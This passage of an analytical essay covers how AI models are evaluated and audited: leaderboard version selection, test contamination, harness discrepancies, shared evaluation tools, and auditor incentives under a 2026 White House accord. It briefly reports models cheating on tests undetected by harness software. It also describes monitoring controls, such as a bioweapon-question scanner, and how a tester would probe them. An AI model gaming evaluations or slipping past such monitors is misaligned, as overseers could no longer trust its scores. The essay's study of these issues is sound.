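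Arena defended selecting the better version. In a statement quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, it called it "a positive thing" if early testing helps developers satisfy millions of people. This is fair if Arena's visitors want what other users want, but the training experiment suggests that pleasing Arena's visitors is partly a separate skill. Arena also replied that it published only the score of the version each developer released. This answer disappointed the blogger Willison because it didn't address the paper's main point. A published score can be accurate for the released version even if its developer selected that version by testing and other developers made no such selection.

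LMArena responded to the criticism of unequal treatment by saying that any developer could submit as many private versions as it liked, if the site had the capacity. Even when applied equally, this policy favours developers with more versions to submit. Singh and colleagues recommended setting a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time per developer, and permanently publishing every score.

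Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer must now confirm in writing that the version tested before release is identical to the one it will release. It must make the model available within two weeks of the score's publication and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Meta's Llama 4 shows why such a rule is useful. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. But the rule wouldn't by itself stop a developer from testing 27 versions and releasing the one with the highest score, even if that score was partly luck.

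The criticism did not persuade users to abandon Arena, and investors kept valuing it more highly. Outsiders could make the criticism largely because Arena had published so many votes. But the most important records, those of the private tests, were missing, so the critics had to find these tests by using prompts designed to reveal which models were behind the anonymous entries.

### When publishing the questions ruins the test

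The best argument against full openness is that published questions get into training data. In 2023 two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, tested GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. Eriksson and colleagues recount that it regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy ones added after that date. The model had probably memorised the answers to the earlier problems.

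SWE-bench Verified, one of the most popular benchmarks of 2025, had a similar problem. It tests whether models can fix faults in real software. OpenAI stopped using it after finding that success increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code during training. Outsiders usually can't check for such exposure. Only 9 of the 30 models in a 2024 study cited by Eriksson and colleagues came with any report on the overlap between training and test data.

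The saturation study provides only weak evidence against keeping tests secret. Its private tests were no less saturated than its public ones, but only 4 of its 60 benchmarks were private. Secrecy is meant to keep models from training on the questions, not to prevent saturation. If models really become better at mathematics, a secret mathematics test will saturate too, but its scores will still reflect their ability.

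Keeping questions secret forces everyone to trust whoever holds them. Epoch AI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, with money from OpenAI. Neither disclosed the funding until OpenAI announced a model that did well on the test. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Nobody has shown that it broke this agreement, but other developers had no way to check.

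Testing a closed model also reveals secret questions to its developer, because the model runs on the developer's computers. The answers can stay hidden, but the developer could hire experts to work them out. Unless the developer agrees not to store the questions, the evaluator has to treat them as partly exposed after the first test.

### Secret questions with open records

Only the questions need to be secret, and only for a while. Everything else about a test can be open:

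| Part of the test | When outsiders can see it |
|---|---|
| Harness, scoring rules and sample questions | From the start |
| A fingerprint of each secret question and its answer | Before the first test |
| Model version, settings and the score on each numbered question | With each result |
| The questions themselves | When they retire |

The fingerprints would expose any later change, as in the public logs of web certificates. The evaluator should add random text to each question before fingerprinting it, because otherwise someone could guess a short answer and check the guess. The scores on individual questions could go into a shared database such as Every Eval Ever, so that others could recalculate the average and add error bars.

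Akhtar and colleagues recommend rotating the hidden questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and each year the evaluator publishes 250 and replaces them with new ones. Outsiders can then find mistakes like those in Humanity's Last Exam, though possibly up to four years late. The 750 questions that stay in the test also let evaluators compare scores from one year to the next, which makes it easier to move to a new version. However, writing 250 good questions a year is expensive.

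Publishing some questions from the beginning also helps detect leaks. Suppose the evaluator divides 1,000 questions at random into a public half and a secret half, and a model scores 85% on the public half and 78% on the secret half. The standard error of the difference is about 2.4 percentage points, so a 7-point gap is unlikely to be chance, and the model has probably seen some of the public questions.

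New questions, like secret ones, can reduce the chance that a model has trained on the test. The AIME has new questions each year, and LiveCodeBench keeps adding recent programming problems. An evaluator can publish every question and still get a fair result by testing a model only on those that appeared after it finished training. Scores from different dates then come from different questions, so comparing two models fairly requires running both on the same recent set.

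## Test software and result formats: what reruns and usage records show

Two models' scores on the same test can't be compared fairly if different software ran the test. MMLU is a knowledge test with four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%. In 2023, on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, Meta's LLaMA 65B scored far lower on MMLU than it had in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how its staff investigated by running the test through three programs: the original code from MMLU's creators at Berkeley, Stanford University's HELM, and the LM Evaluation Harness, which the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI maintains and the leaderboard used.

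| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The choice of program changed the ranking as well as the scores. The LM Evaluation Harness put Falcon 40B ahead of LLaMA 65B, while the other two programs put Falcon about 7 or 8 points behind. GPT-NeoX scored about as well as random guessing in two of the programs and somewhat better in the third.

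### What the three programs did differently

Some of the differences were in the wording of the prompts. Only the Berkeley code and HELM began by naming the subject, such as US foreign policy. HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness wrote "Question:" before each question, and only the LM Evaluation Harness wrote "Choices:" before the options. All three showed the model five solved examples first.

The programs also disagreed about what counts as an answer:

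- The Berkeley code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest.
- HELM took whatever the model was most likely to write next, so a model that preferred some other word got no credit.
- The LM Evaluation Harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

Suppose the right answer is C, and the model gives the letter C a probability of 40% and the letter A 30%. The Berkeley code marks this as correct. Suppose also that the text of C has ten tokens (the words or word fragments that a model reads and writes), the text of A has five, and the model gives each of these tokens a probability of 80%. The full answer C then has a probability of about 4% (0.4 × 0.8¹⁰), and A has about 10% (0.3 × 0.8⁵). Comparing full answers therefore marks the same model wrong, because each extra token lowers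 an answer's probability. A programmer can correct for length by averaging the logarithm of the probability over the tokens, which gives −0.29 for C and −0.39 for A, so C again scores higher.

According to a discussion on Hugging Face, part of the gap came from a bug in how the leaderboard's version of the harness handled tokens, which put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. The bug can't explain why GPT-NeoX scored higher with the harness, so the choice of method probably mattered too.

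Volunteers rewrote the harness's MMLU test to match the Berkeley code while Hugging Face was still writing up its findings, and the company started rerunning the whole leaderboard. The repair was quick because anyone could read and change the code and Meta's published score had alerted people to the problem.

The habit of comparing scores from different set-ups lasted longer. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reran the test on the major models with standard prompts, published every prompt and answer, and compared the results with the scores that developers had reported. It still had to make an exception to the standard prompts for Anthropic's Claude.

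### One total loss, two perplexities

Two programs can also agree completely about what a model did and still report different numbers. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, give an example using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Researchers often use it to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. A program adds up the model's loss over the whole text, which is larger when the model gave the actual words a low probability. It then calculates

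perplexity = e^(total loss / N).

The evaluation script for GPTQ, a compression method, calculates perplexity by averaging the loss over tokens. The LM Evaluation Harness can average it over words instead. For Llama-2-7B on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the total loss was the same, but averaging over tokens gave a perplexity of 5.47 and averaging over words gave 8.79.

The average loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, so it was 1.699 per token and 2.174 per word. Dividing the second by the first shows that the text had about 1.28 tokens per word. A passage of 1,000 words would therefore have about 1,280 tokens and a total loss of about 2,174:

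- by tokens, e^(2,174 / 1,280) = e^1.699 ≈ 5.47;
- by words, e^(2,174 / 1,000) = e^2.174 ≈ 8.79.

Compression barely changed Llama-2, but someone who measured the compressed model's perplexity by words, got 8.9 and compared it with the published per-token figure of 5.47 would conclude that compression had ruined it. The choice of measure also affects comparisons between models. OPT-6.7B, an older model, scored 10.86 by tokens and 12.29 by words, so Llama-2's perplexity is half of OPT's by tokens but only 28% lower by words. The gap is wider by tokens because Llama-2 splits the text into smaller pieces, which are easier to predict.

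A converter can fix this problem exactly if the log records the numbers of tokens and words. It can't do the same for MMLU, because a score based on full answers doesn't show which letter the model would have written. The evaluator needs either the model's detailed outputs or a new run.

### What evaluators leave out of the record

Batzner and colleagues built Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public database for evaluation results. By May 2026 it held roughly 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, which had arrived in 31 different formats. The table shows how often some important facts were present, counting each format equally:

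| Information | Average share of results that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the test data | 96% |
| Number of samples behind the score | 30% |
| Platform that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum length of an answer | 23% |
| Number of parameters in the model | 3% |

If every result counts equally instead, the platform is missing or unknown for more than 98% of them. This is a serious gap, because Epoch AI found that hosting companies were the biggest source of variation in its results.

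These figures probably make evaluators look somewhat worse than they are. About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and a paper may report the temperature in an appendix that never reaches the database. The platform field is meant for models that run on someone else's servers, so it can correctly be blank for a model run on the evaluator's own computers. But a reader who has only the database still can't tell whether two scores are comparable.

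### Rerunning HELM's published results

HELM publishes its prompts, answers and item-by-item scores, so it is one of the easier projects to check. Batzner and colleagues reran three older models (Pythia 6.9B, Vicuna 7B and Falcon 7B) on 14 of HELM's benchmarks, converted their logs and HELM's to the shared format, and matched them by the content of each question. This worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

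All three failures involved a test of whether two shop listings describe the same product. HELM draws 1,000 pairs of listings at random, using a fixed seed so that everyone gets the same ones. But an update to pandas, a common library for handling data, had changed the order of the rows, so the same seed now picked 1,000 completely different pairs. The question numbers still matched, so anyone who compared the two runs by number would have compared answers to different questions without any warning.

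On a reasoning test, all of Pythia's answers in HELM's official record were empty and scored zero. HELM was set to end each answer at the first line break, and the hosted copy of Pythia began every answer with one. The local copy produced real answers and got a few of them right. A reader of the official score would reasonably think that Pythia had answered the questions incorrectly.

Scores on a test of factual knowledge matched only about 92% of the time for all three models, but this was probably harmless because the test samples answers at random by design. If each item has a 4% chance of being scored correct, two independent runs will agree on about 92% of items (0.04² + 0.96²). The actual comparison was slightly more complicated, because the official log stored one answer per question and the new one stored five.

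Smaller disagreements remained on several other tests, mostly for Pythia, and the researchers couldn't establish why. All three models are old and weak, so newer ones may give steadier answers, but a library update that silently changes the questions would affect a strong model just as much.

### A shared format that keeps the old ones

People can use Every Eval Ever without giving up their harness. It has converters for logs from HELM, the LM Evaluation Harness and the UK government's Inspect, and volunteers have written more for individual leaderboards. Each converted record includes who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means, including whether higher is better. A second file can hold the individual questions and answers.

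The format requires few fields, so it can include old results that a stricter format would exclude, but new evaluators can also keep leaving out the temperature setting. As with XBRL, automatic checks can confirm that a record has the right fields and data types, but not that the score is correct.

The converters can also introduce errors. If the LM Evaluation Harness's log has no numerical score for a question, the converter gives the answer a zero and marks it incorrect. An empty field would be safer, because a zero makes a missing result look the same as a failure.

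Converting results only partly reduces lock-in. An organisation that changes harness can carry over its old scores but still has to rewrite its tests.

The project is fairly open. Anyone can read the format, download the records and propose changes. A small group of core maintainers makes the final decisions, by majority if they can't agree, and publishes the objections. Nobody can edit a record after the project accepts it. A correction goes into a new record that points to the old one, and a withdrawn record stays visible with a label.

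The maintainers also decline to choose between two valid results, so both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores can stay in the database, each with the name of the harness that produced it. This seems sensible, although a user who wants one number must still decide which to trust. The rules for corrections and withdrawals were untested when Batzner and colleagues described them, because nobody had yet disputed a contribution.

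The format works best for text tests of a single model. It only partly covers images, human votes such as Arena's, and agents working together. It also can't recover what happened inside a harness. The converted logs revealed Pythia's empty answers, but the researchers needed HELM's own files and old source code to explain them.

### Where harnesses go wrong

To find out what goes wrong in practice, Zhao and colleagues collected the bug reports, feature requests and questions that users posted about 57 open-source harnesses. They labelled a sample by hand, used a language model to label the rest, and identified 16,560 issues about running evaluations.

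The largest share of issues, 41.4%, arose when users were connecting the harness to a model, dataset or grader. Missing features caused 24.3% of issues, poor documentation 20.3%, and inadequate checks on inputs and outputs 17.2%. Only 8.3% were errors in which the code ran normally but calculated the wrong result.

Wrong results are rarer but much harder to notice. One program was supposed to measure how well two image regions overlap but calculated something else, and its scores looked plausible. The LM Evaluation Harness gave LLaMA 3.1 8B nearly perfect marks for summarising documents because of a bug, which a user discovered by comparing the scores with published papers. The harness also misclassified over 8,000 answers in a test of social bias because the code relied on "unknown" answers always appearing in certain positions.

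One of the study's categories comes close to lock-in. It covers design choices so basic that developers would have to restructure the software to change them, and it accounts for only 3.3% of the issues. Most of the other problems, like the missing error bars, look like ordinary unfinished work. Just five of the 57 harnesses can automatically warn users when a model's score drops between runs.

An issue count is an imperfect measure of lock-in. It counts a spelling mistake in the manual the same as a false safety score. Popular harnesses have more issues because they have more users. Someone who strongly dislikes a harness's basic design may stop using it without filing an issue.

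### Two organisations that changed harness

A more direct test of lock-in is whether organisations with years of work in one harness can move to another. Apollo Research and METR, two independent groups that test advanced AI models, have each replaced their in-house software with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released as open source in May 2024. According to UK AISI's *Inspect*, a test consists of a set of questions, one or more steps for getting an answer from the model, and a scorer. Other programmers can add their own parts.

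Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* sets out the drawbacks and benefits of switching test software unusually clearly. Apollo had run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework. It expected that moving its existing tests to Inspect might take weeks and would create new bugs. It would also lose control over design decisions and might have to wait longer for new features. But sharing tests with partners had been painful because each used different software, and Apollo expected Inspect to add features that would take Apollo months to build. It decided to switch after a three-month trial.

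METR had developed its harness, Vivaria, in 2023. It uses the results to estimate each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Before switching, METR ran five models on the same tasks in both programs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Model | Vivaria, in minutes | Inspect, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
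| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts and tools suited them. The other differences, including the large one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, could be due to chance. When METR ran three of the models on its new, larger set of tasks, the two programs gave almost the same results.

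The switch also left gaps in the historical record, because METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The others were no longer available, would have needed major changes to work with the new tools, or were too weak to affect the trend. METR also changed its tasks at the same time. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the time horizon fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small share to the new software.

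Rebuilding old results costs much more for agents than for simple tests. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in their database would cost about $221,000 at mid-range prices, or a little under a dollar per result, assuming each benchmark has 1,000 short questions. A full run of one system on CocoaBench, a test for agents, cost between $111 and $342. As evaluators test more agents, the cost of redoing past results will give them more reason to stay with the same harness, unless they kept logs that other software can read.

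Apollo's and METR's moves show that a skilled organisation can leave a harness when it has a good reason. But both left private or little-used tools for Inspect, which is more popular. Such a switch is relatively easy, and Arthur's model would predict it. Leaving Inspect would be harder, because an organisation would give up the shared tests and common language that attracted it. I know of no major evaluator that has tried.

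### The risks of sharing one tool

Inspect is becoming the common tool that Apollo hoped for. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports more than 240 contributors to the software and over 200 ready-made tests in a companion collection, Inspect Evals. METR has built its own open-source platform on top of Inspect. Transluce's *Inspect* describes a feature that loads Inspect's logs into Docent, an analysis tool built outside UK AISI. Each such addition makes Inspect more useful and so harder to leave, though its published log format makes switching easier because a rival harness could read the same logs.

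Institutes that share software also share its bugs. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, based its version of the hacking test Cybench on the code in Inspect Evals, according to a UK institute employee quoted by Arcadia Impact, which maintains the collection. If the British and American institutes get the same Cybench score, the match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because a mistake in the shared code would affect both.

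In 2025, staff at the two institutes told Arcadia Impact about tests that crashed, badly configured tools, and models whose cheating the software didn't detect. They didn't fully trust the tests and repeated the quality checks themselves. An update to one of Hugging Face's software libraries had also stopped some tests from working.

A popular open tool has more people looking for bugs, and reports from users of Inspect Evals have helped improve Inspect. But people found the LLaMA and summarisation errors by comparing a harness's scores with results from elsewhere. If everyone used one harness, they would have fewer independent results to compare. Running a sample of tests in a second program, as METR did before it switched, would preserve this check with modest extra work. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend that developers compare separate implementations of a scoring rule before releasing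 it.

Dependence on one funder is a more immediate problem. The UK institute had paid for Inspect Evals since the project began. In 2025, Arcadia Impact asked for enough money to increase its staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time workers to 3. Instead, budget limits and a new tax requirement cut the staff to 1.2 while the number of users kept growing. Arcadia warned that without another $50,000 it would have to nearly stop fixing bugs and reviewing contributions, or cut back its management. Private donors supplied the money, but one of them said a larger funder should take over in the long term.

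A collection of tests that several governments and laboratories relied on nearly lost much of its maintenance for lack of a sum that any of them could easily have paid. Each user benefits whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to contribute.

### OpenAI and Promptfoo

Commercial ownership brings more money and a different conflict of interest. Companies use Promptfoo, an open-source program, to test AI applications, including by attacking them to find security flaws. On 9 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy the company behind Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents. *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, by Webster and D'Angelo, reports that by then more than 350,000 developers had used Promptfoo, about 130,000 were active each month, and its customers included teams at over a quarter of the Fortune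 500.

Promptfoo's founders promised to keep the program open source and to continue supporting models from many providers. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* adds that OpenAI pledged to keep the current licence. These promises matter because customers can use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors. Even without falsifying scores, OpenAI could gain an advantage by supporting its own new models on the day of release and its rivals' a month later. There is no evidence here that it has done so, and users could add the missing support themselves.

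OpenAI's Evals service let customers create tests, run them and store the results on OpenAI's website. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would close the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers could no longer change existing tests from 31 October, and the service would shut down on 30 November. OpenAI recommended Promptfoo as the replacement.

This gave customers almost six months, but they had to do much of the work by hand. In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) tells them to recreate their prompts, test cases and scoring rules in Promptfoo. It warns that some scores may differ and advises customers to check any recreated grader before relying on it, especially if the grader is a language model. A user of OpenAI's forum, cboisen, wrote in *Deprecation notice* that they had expected to export a working Promptfoo test but could find only a download of results. Another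 participant explained that such a file doesn't contain enough information to rerun the test.

These customers may end up less locked in than before in one respect, because Promptfoo keeps tests in ordinary files that they can store, copy and run with models from other companies. But they had to move because the vendor decided to close the service, and the vendor chose which replacement to recommend.

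### What an open licence protects

An open licence lets anyone copy the code, change it and keep using it. If OpenAI stopped developing Promptfoo or dropped its competitors' models, users could continue from the last open version under a new name. Inspect's users could do the same if the British government lost interest in it. This protects users from an owner who wants to raise prices or shut people out, a protection that customers of the closed Evals service did not have.

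The licence doesn't oblige anyone to maintain the code, however. METR's *Vivaria* is still available, but METR is winding down work on new features and advises new projects to use Inspect. Harnesses need constant maintenance because the models, datasets and libraries they depend on keep changing. Arcadia Impact put the cost of about three full-time staff for Inspect Evals at £90,000 for three months, which is £360,000 a year. A group that copied the collection would need a similar amount to maintain it to the same standard.

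A licence also doesn't give users a say in development priorities. Apollo was reassured about Inspect because Inspect's developers answered questions within hours and often added features by the next morning. That was a good reason to trust the team, but a licence doesn't guarantee that kind of support. Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, has since founded Meridian Labs, and the software's future depends partly on whether the people and organisations around it keep contributing.

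The licence does not cover hosted data. A company that keeps its test cases and logs in its own files can change harness with some weeks of work, as Apollo expected to. If the only copies are on a vendor's website, open code elsewhere is little help, and the company can export only what the vendor allows.

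## The market for AI auditors and certificates

A company can download an evaluation harness for free, but it has to hire an auditor. On 29 September 2026, the largest AI developers promised to hire auditors. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

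### What the six companies promised

The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It commits each company to four layers of control, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
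2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding, but the signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

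The accord gave no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the following, as Stan reported:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
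| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

A company may sign its auditor's contract a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The scope and fee in the contract could then shape the audit more than the standards do, and the company helps set all three.

The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's December statement, which refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". Suppose a company scans every conversation for questions about biological weapons and has staff review the suspicious ones. An auditor of controls could confirm that the scanner runs and that staff read what it flags, and the company could pass even if the scanner missed most of the dangerous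 questions. Someone testing safety would try to get such a question past the scanner.

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. The four layers also don't require anyone to publish the findings, although the signatories wrote that the layers would give the public confidence. The gaps are real, even though Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

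### The first evaluators

Two of the companies had already begun choosing evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

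Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Its solution is to let outsiders see the private material and publish their conclusions. This is a reasonable alternative to fully open records, but readers then have to trust the evaluator. Under Anthropic's conditions, evaluators need expertise, should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

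These conditions are open to interpretation. Accenture sells services that use Anthropic's models, under a partnership the two companies announced in December 2025. This income is probably a small part of Accenture's revenue, but the company still benefits when customers trust those models. METR built its reputation while declining payment from developers for its evaluations, although it accepted free access to their models. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) points to the more usual arrangement, in which the laboratory being evaluated pays the evaluator.

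OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI presents this as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choices but objects that the agreements offer less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Because the promise was voluntary, OpenAI itself decides what counts as keeping it.

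People also disagree about which evaluators to trust. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence to look for the most effective ways of doing good and have long worried about AI. Rules about payment alone would not settle this dispute. But excluding everyone with such ties could remove some of the most experienced evaluators from a small field. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, had earlier cited one AI company's observation that evaluation talent was concentrated inside AI laboratories.

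### Who does what in an audit

An audit involves at least five jobs, and its credibility depends on who does each of them:

| Job | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | ISO and IEC committees | AIUC | Accountants' institute (AICPA) | Each company, for its own controls |
| Approve the auditor | Accreditation body | AIUC | State licensing boards | Nobody |
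| Do the audit | Certification firm | Approved audit firm | Licensed accounting firm | Auditor the company hires |
| Pay | Audited company | Audited company | Audited company | Not specified |
| Read the result | Customers see a certificate | Customers and insurers | Customers, usually in confidence | Board committee |

ISO/IEC 42001 separates these jobs most clearly. ISO and IEC write the rules but don't certify anyone. A company picks a certification firm, and an accreditation body such as UKAS in Britain checks that firm, partly by watching it conduct audits. The firm may not advise a client on the system it will certify.

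This doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the company still pays the certification firm, which in turn pays the accreditation body. But an accreditation body accredits many firms, so it can usually afford to lose a bad one's fees. A certification firm, like the auditors in Gujarat, has more to lose by failing a client.

The certificate also covers less than a customer might expect. It applies to an organisation's management system, including whether the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and reviewed its own performance, but it doesn't show that a particular model is safe. A company could follow its procedures carefully and still sell a chatbot that reveals private data.

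### The case for AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents owned by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in 2025. AIUC maintains the standard, approves the firms that audit against it and offers insurance for losses that agents cause. It therefore has a commercial reason to want many certificates issued, and it can approve a lenient auditor without another body's agreement.

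AIUC's main argument for this design is speed. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, and the companion standard for its auditors followed in July 2025. AI agents changed a lot in that time. A single owner can update a standard every quarter and replace a weak test without waiting for dozens of national delegations to agree.

AIUC-1 also requires technical tests of the agent itself every quarter. If a software update disabled a safeguard on a random day and the next test was certain to reveal it, the fault would go undetected for an average of six or seven weeks with quarterly tests, compared with six months with annual tests.

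Auditors need to run enough tests to find rare faults. An agent that leaks private data in one conversation out of 1,000 has about a 61% chance of getting through 500 independent test conversations without a leak (0.999⁵⁰⁰). With 3,000 conversations, the chance falls to about 5%. A customer therefore needs to know how many tests the agent was given as well as whether it passed.

The insurance could make AIUC stricter, because bad certificates can lead to expensive claims. Suppose AIUC earns $20,000 from certifying an agent and would bear up to $1 million in losses. If a weak agent has a 5% chance of causing the full loss and a sound one has a 1% chance, certifying the weak agent adds $40,000 in expected claims, twice the fee. But if only one in ten certified companies buys the insurance, the average extra cost is $4,000, and certifying the weak agent becomes profitable. The incentive is also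 weaker if another insurer bears the losses, or if the policy excludes the harms the public cares about most.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which also backed early work on XBRL, now has a joint offering with AIUC. According to Desai, it combines AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination. This gives AIUC-1 access to a large profession and its existing clients, which could help it spread much faster than a start-up could manage alone. It also ties the new certificate to SOC 2 reports, which have well-known weaknesses.

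### What a SOC 2 report tells a customer

A SOC 2 report describes how a company protects other people's data. Many business customers refuse to buy software without one. The AICPA introduced SOC reports about fifteen years ago to replace SAS 70, the accounting audit that certificate authorities used in the 1990s.

The company first describes its system and decides what the report will cover. Security is required, while availability, confidentiality, privacy and the reliability of processing are optional. The company then lists its controls, such as closing the accounts of departing employees within a day, and hires an accounting firm to examine them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

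For a control that operates often, the auditor tests a sample, commonly of about 25 cases. If the company fails to close 5% of accounts on time, there's about a 28% chance that the sample contains no failures (0.95²⁵). A clean result is therefore some evidence that the control works, but not proof. The report may also leave out the company's suppliers, which is an important gap for AI products because many of them send customers' data to a model that another company runs.

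Customers rarely study the details of an audit. A purchasing department with hundreds of suppliers often just checks that each has a report, which favors the cheapest auditor who can produce one over more careful competitors. Careful certificate authorities had the same problem when browsers showed an identical padlock for every certificate.

Software has made these reports much cheaper. It supplies ready-made policies and lists of controls, collects evidence from a company's systems and often recommends an audit firm. Security specialists complain that the reports can be almost identical, which makes it hard to tell how much the auditor examined.

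Identical results across an auditor's reports are more suspicious than standard wording, which makes reports easier to compare. Suppose a typical report covers 60 controls, and the auditor has an independent 1% chance of finding a problem with each. About 55% of reports would be clean, but the chance of ten clean reports in a row would be about 0.2%. An auditor who never finds a problem probably has either exceptional clients or poor methods. Customers can't easily compare an auditor's reports, because companies usually share SOC 2 reports only under confidentiality agreements.

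AI assurance already has some of the same features. Firms such as Schellman and Sensiba sell both types of audit, often to the same clients, who choose and pay them. But AIUC-1 differs usefully in that it specifies requirements, instead of letting each company write its own list of controls, and tests the product. A fair test of whether this is enough would be whether certified agents cause fewer incidents than similar uncertified agents. The comparison would have to account for the possibility that companies seeking certificates are more careful to begin with.

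### How regulation entrenched the credit rating agencies

Markets for paid opinions can last a long time once the law depends on them. A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. John Moody began selling ratings of railway bonds to investors in 1909. In the early 1970s, the main agencies began charging bond issuers instead. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it too easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

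In 1975 the SEC began letting brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, but only if the ratings came from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". The SEC gave this status to Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Other regulators later used the same category in their own rules.

Suppose a broker needs $8 million less capital for a $100 million holding if a recognised agency has rated it. An unrecognised agency can't offer this saving, however accurate its ratings are. The issuer therefore has a good reason to pay a recognised agency even if investors learn nothing from the rating.

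The SEC published no formal criteria for recognising new agencies. It recognised only four more in the next 25 years, and by the end of 2000 mergers had reduced the total to the original three. An agency needed a national reputation to gain recognition, but found it hard to build that reputation without recognition. An SEC rule caused much of this entrenchment, which is closer to lock-in than anything yet visible in AI auditing.

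The agencies' mistakes became very costly in the financial crisis. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The payment system was only partly to blame, since poor models and a nationwide fall in house prices also contributed. But an issuer could shop around for the most favourable rating, and an agency that insisted on tougher terms risked losing the business.

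Reform came in two main steps. A 2006 law set out how an agency could apply for recognition and gave the SEC a deadline for deciding. Ten agencies had recognition by 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to end their reliance on ratings and the SEC to inspect each recognised agency every year. Agencies also had to disclose more about their methods and past accuracy.

Congress considered a more radical change: having an independent board assign agencies to rate complex securities. This resembles the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat. In the final law, Congress asked the SEC to study the idea. The SEC never adopted it, so issuers still choose and pay their raters.

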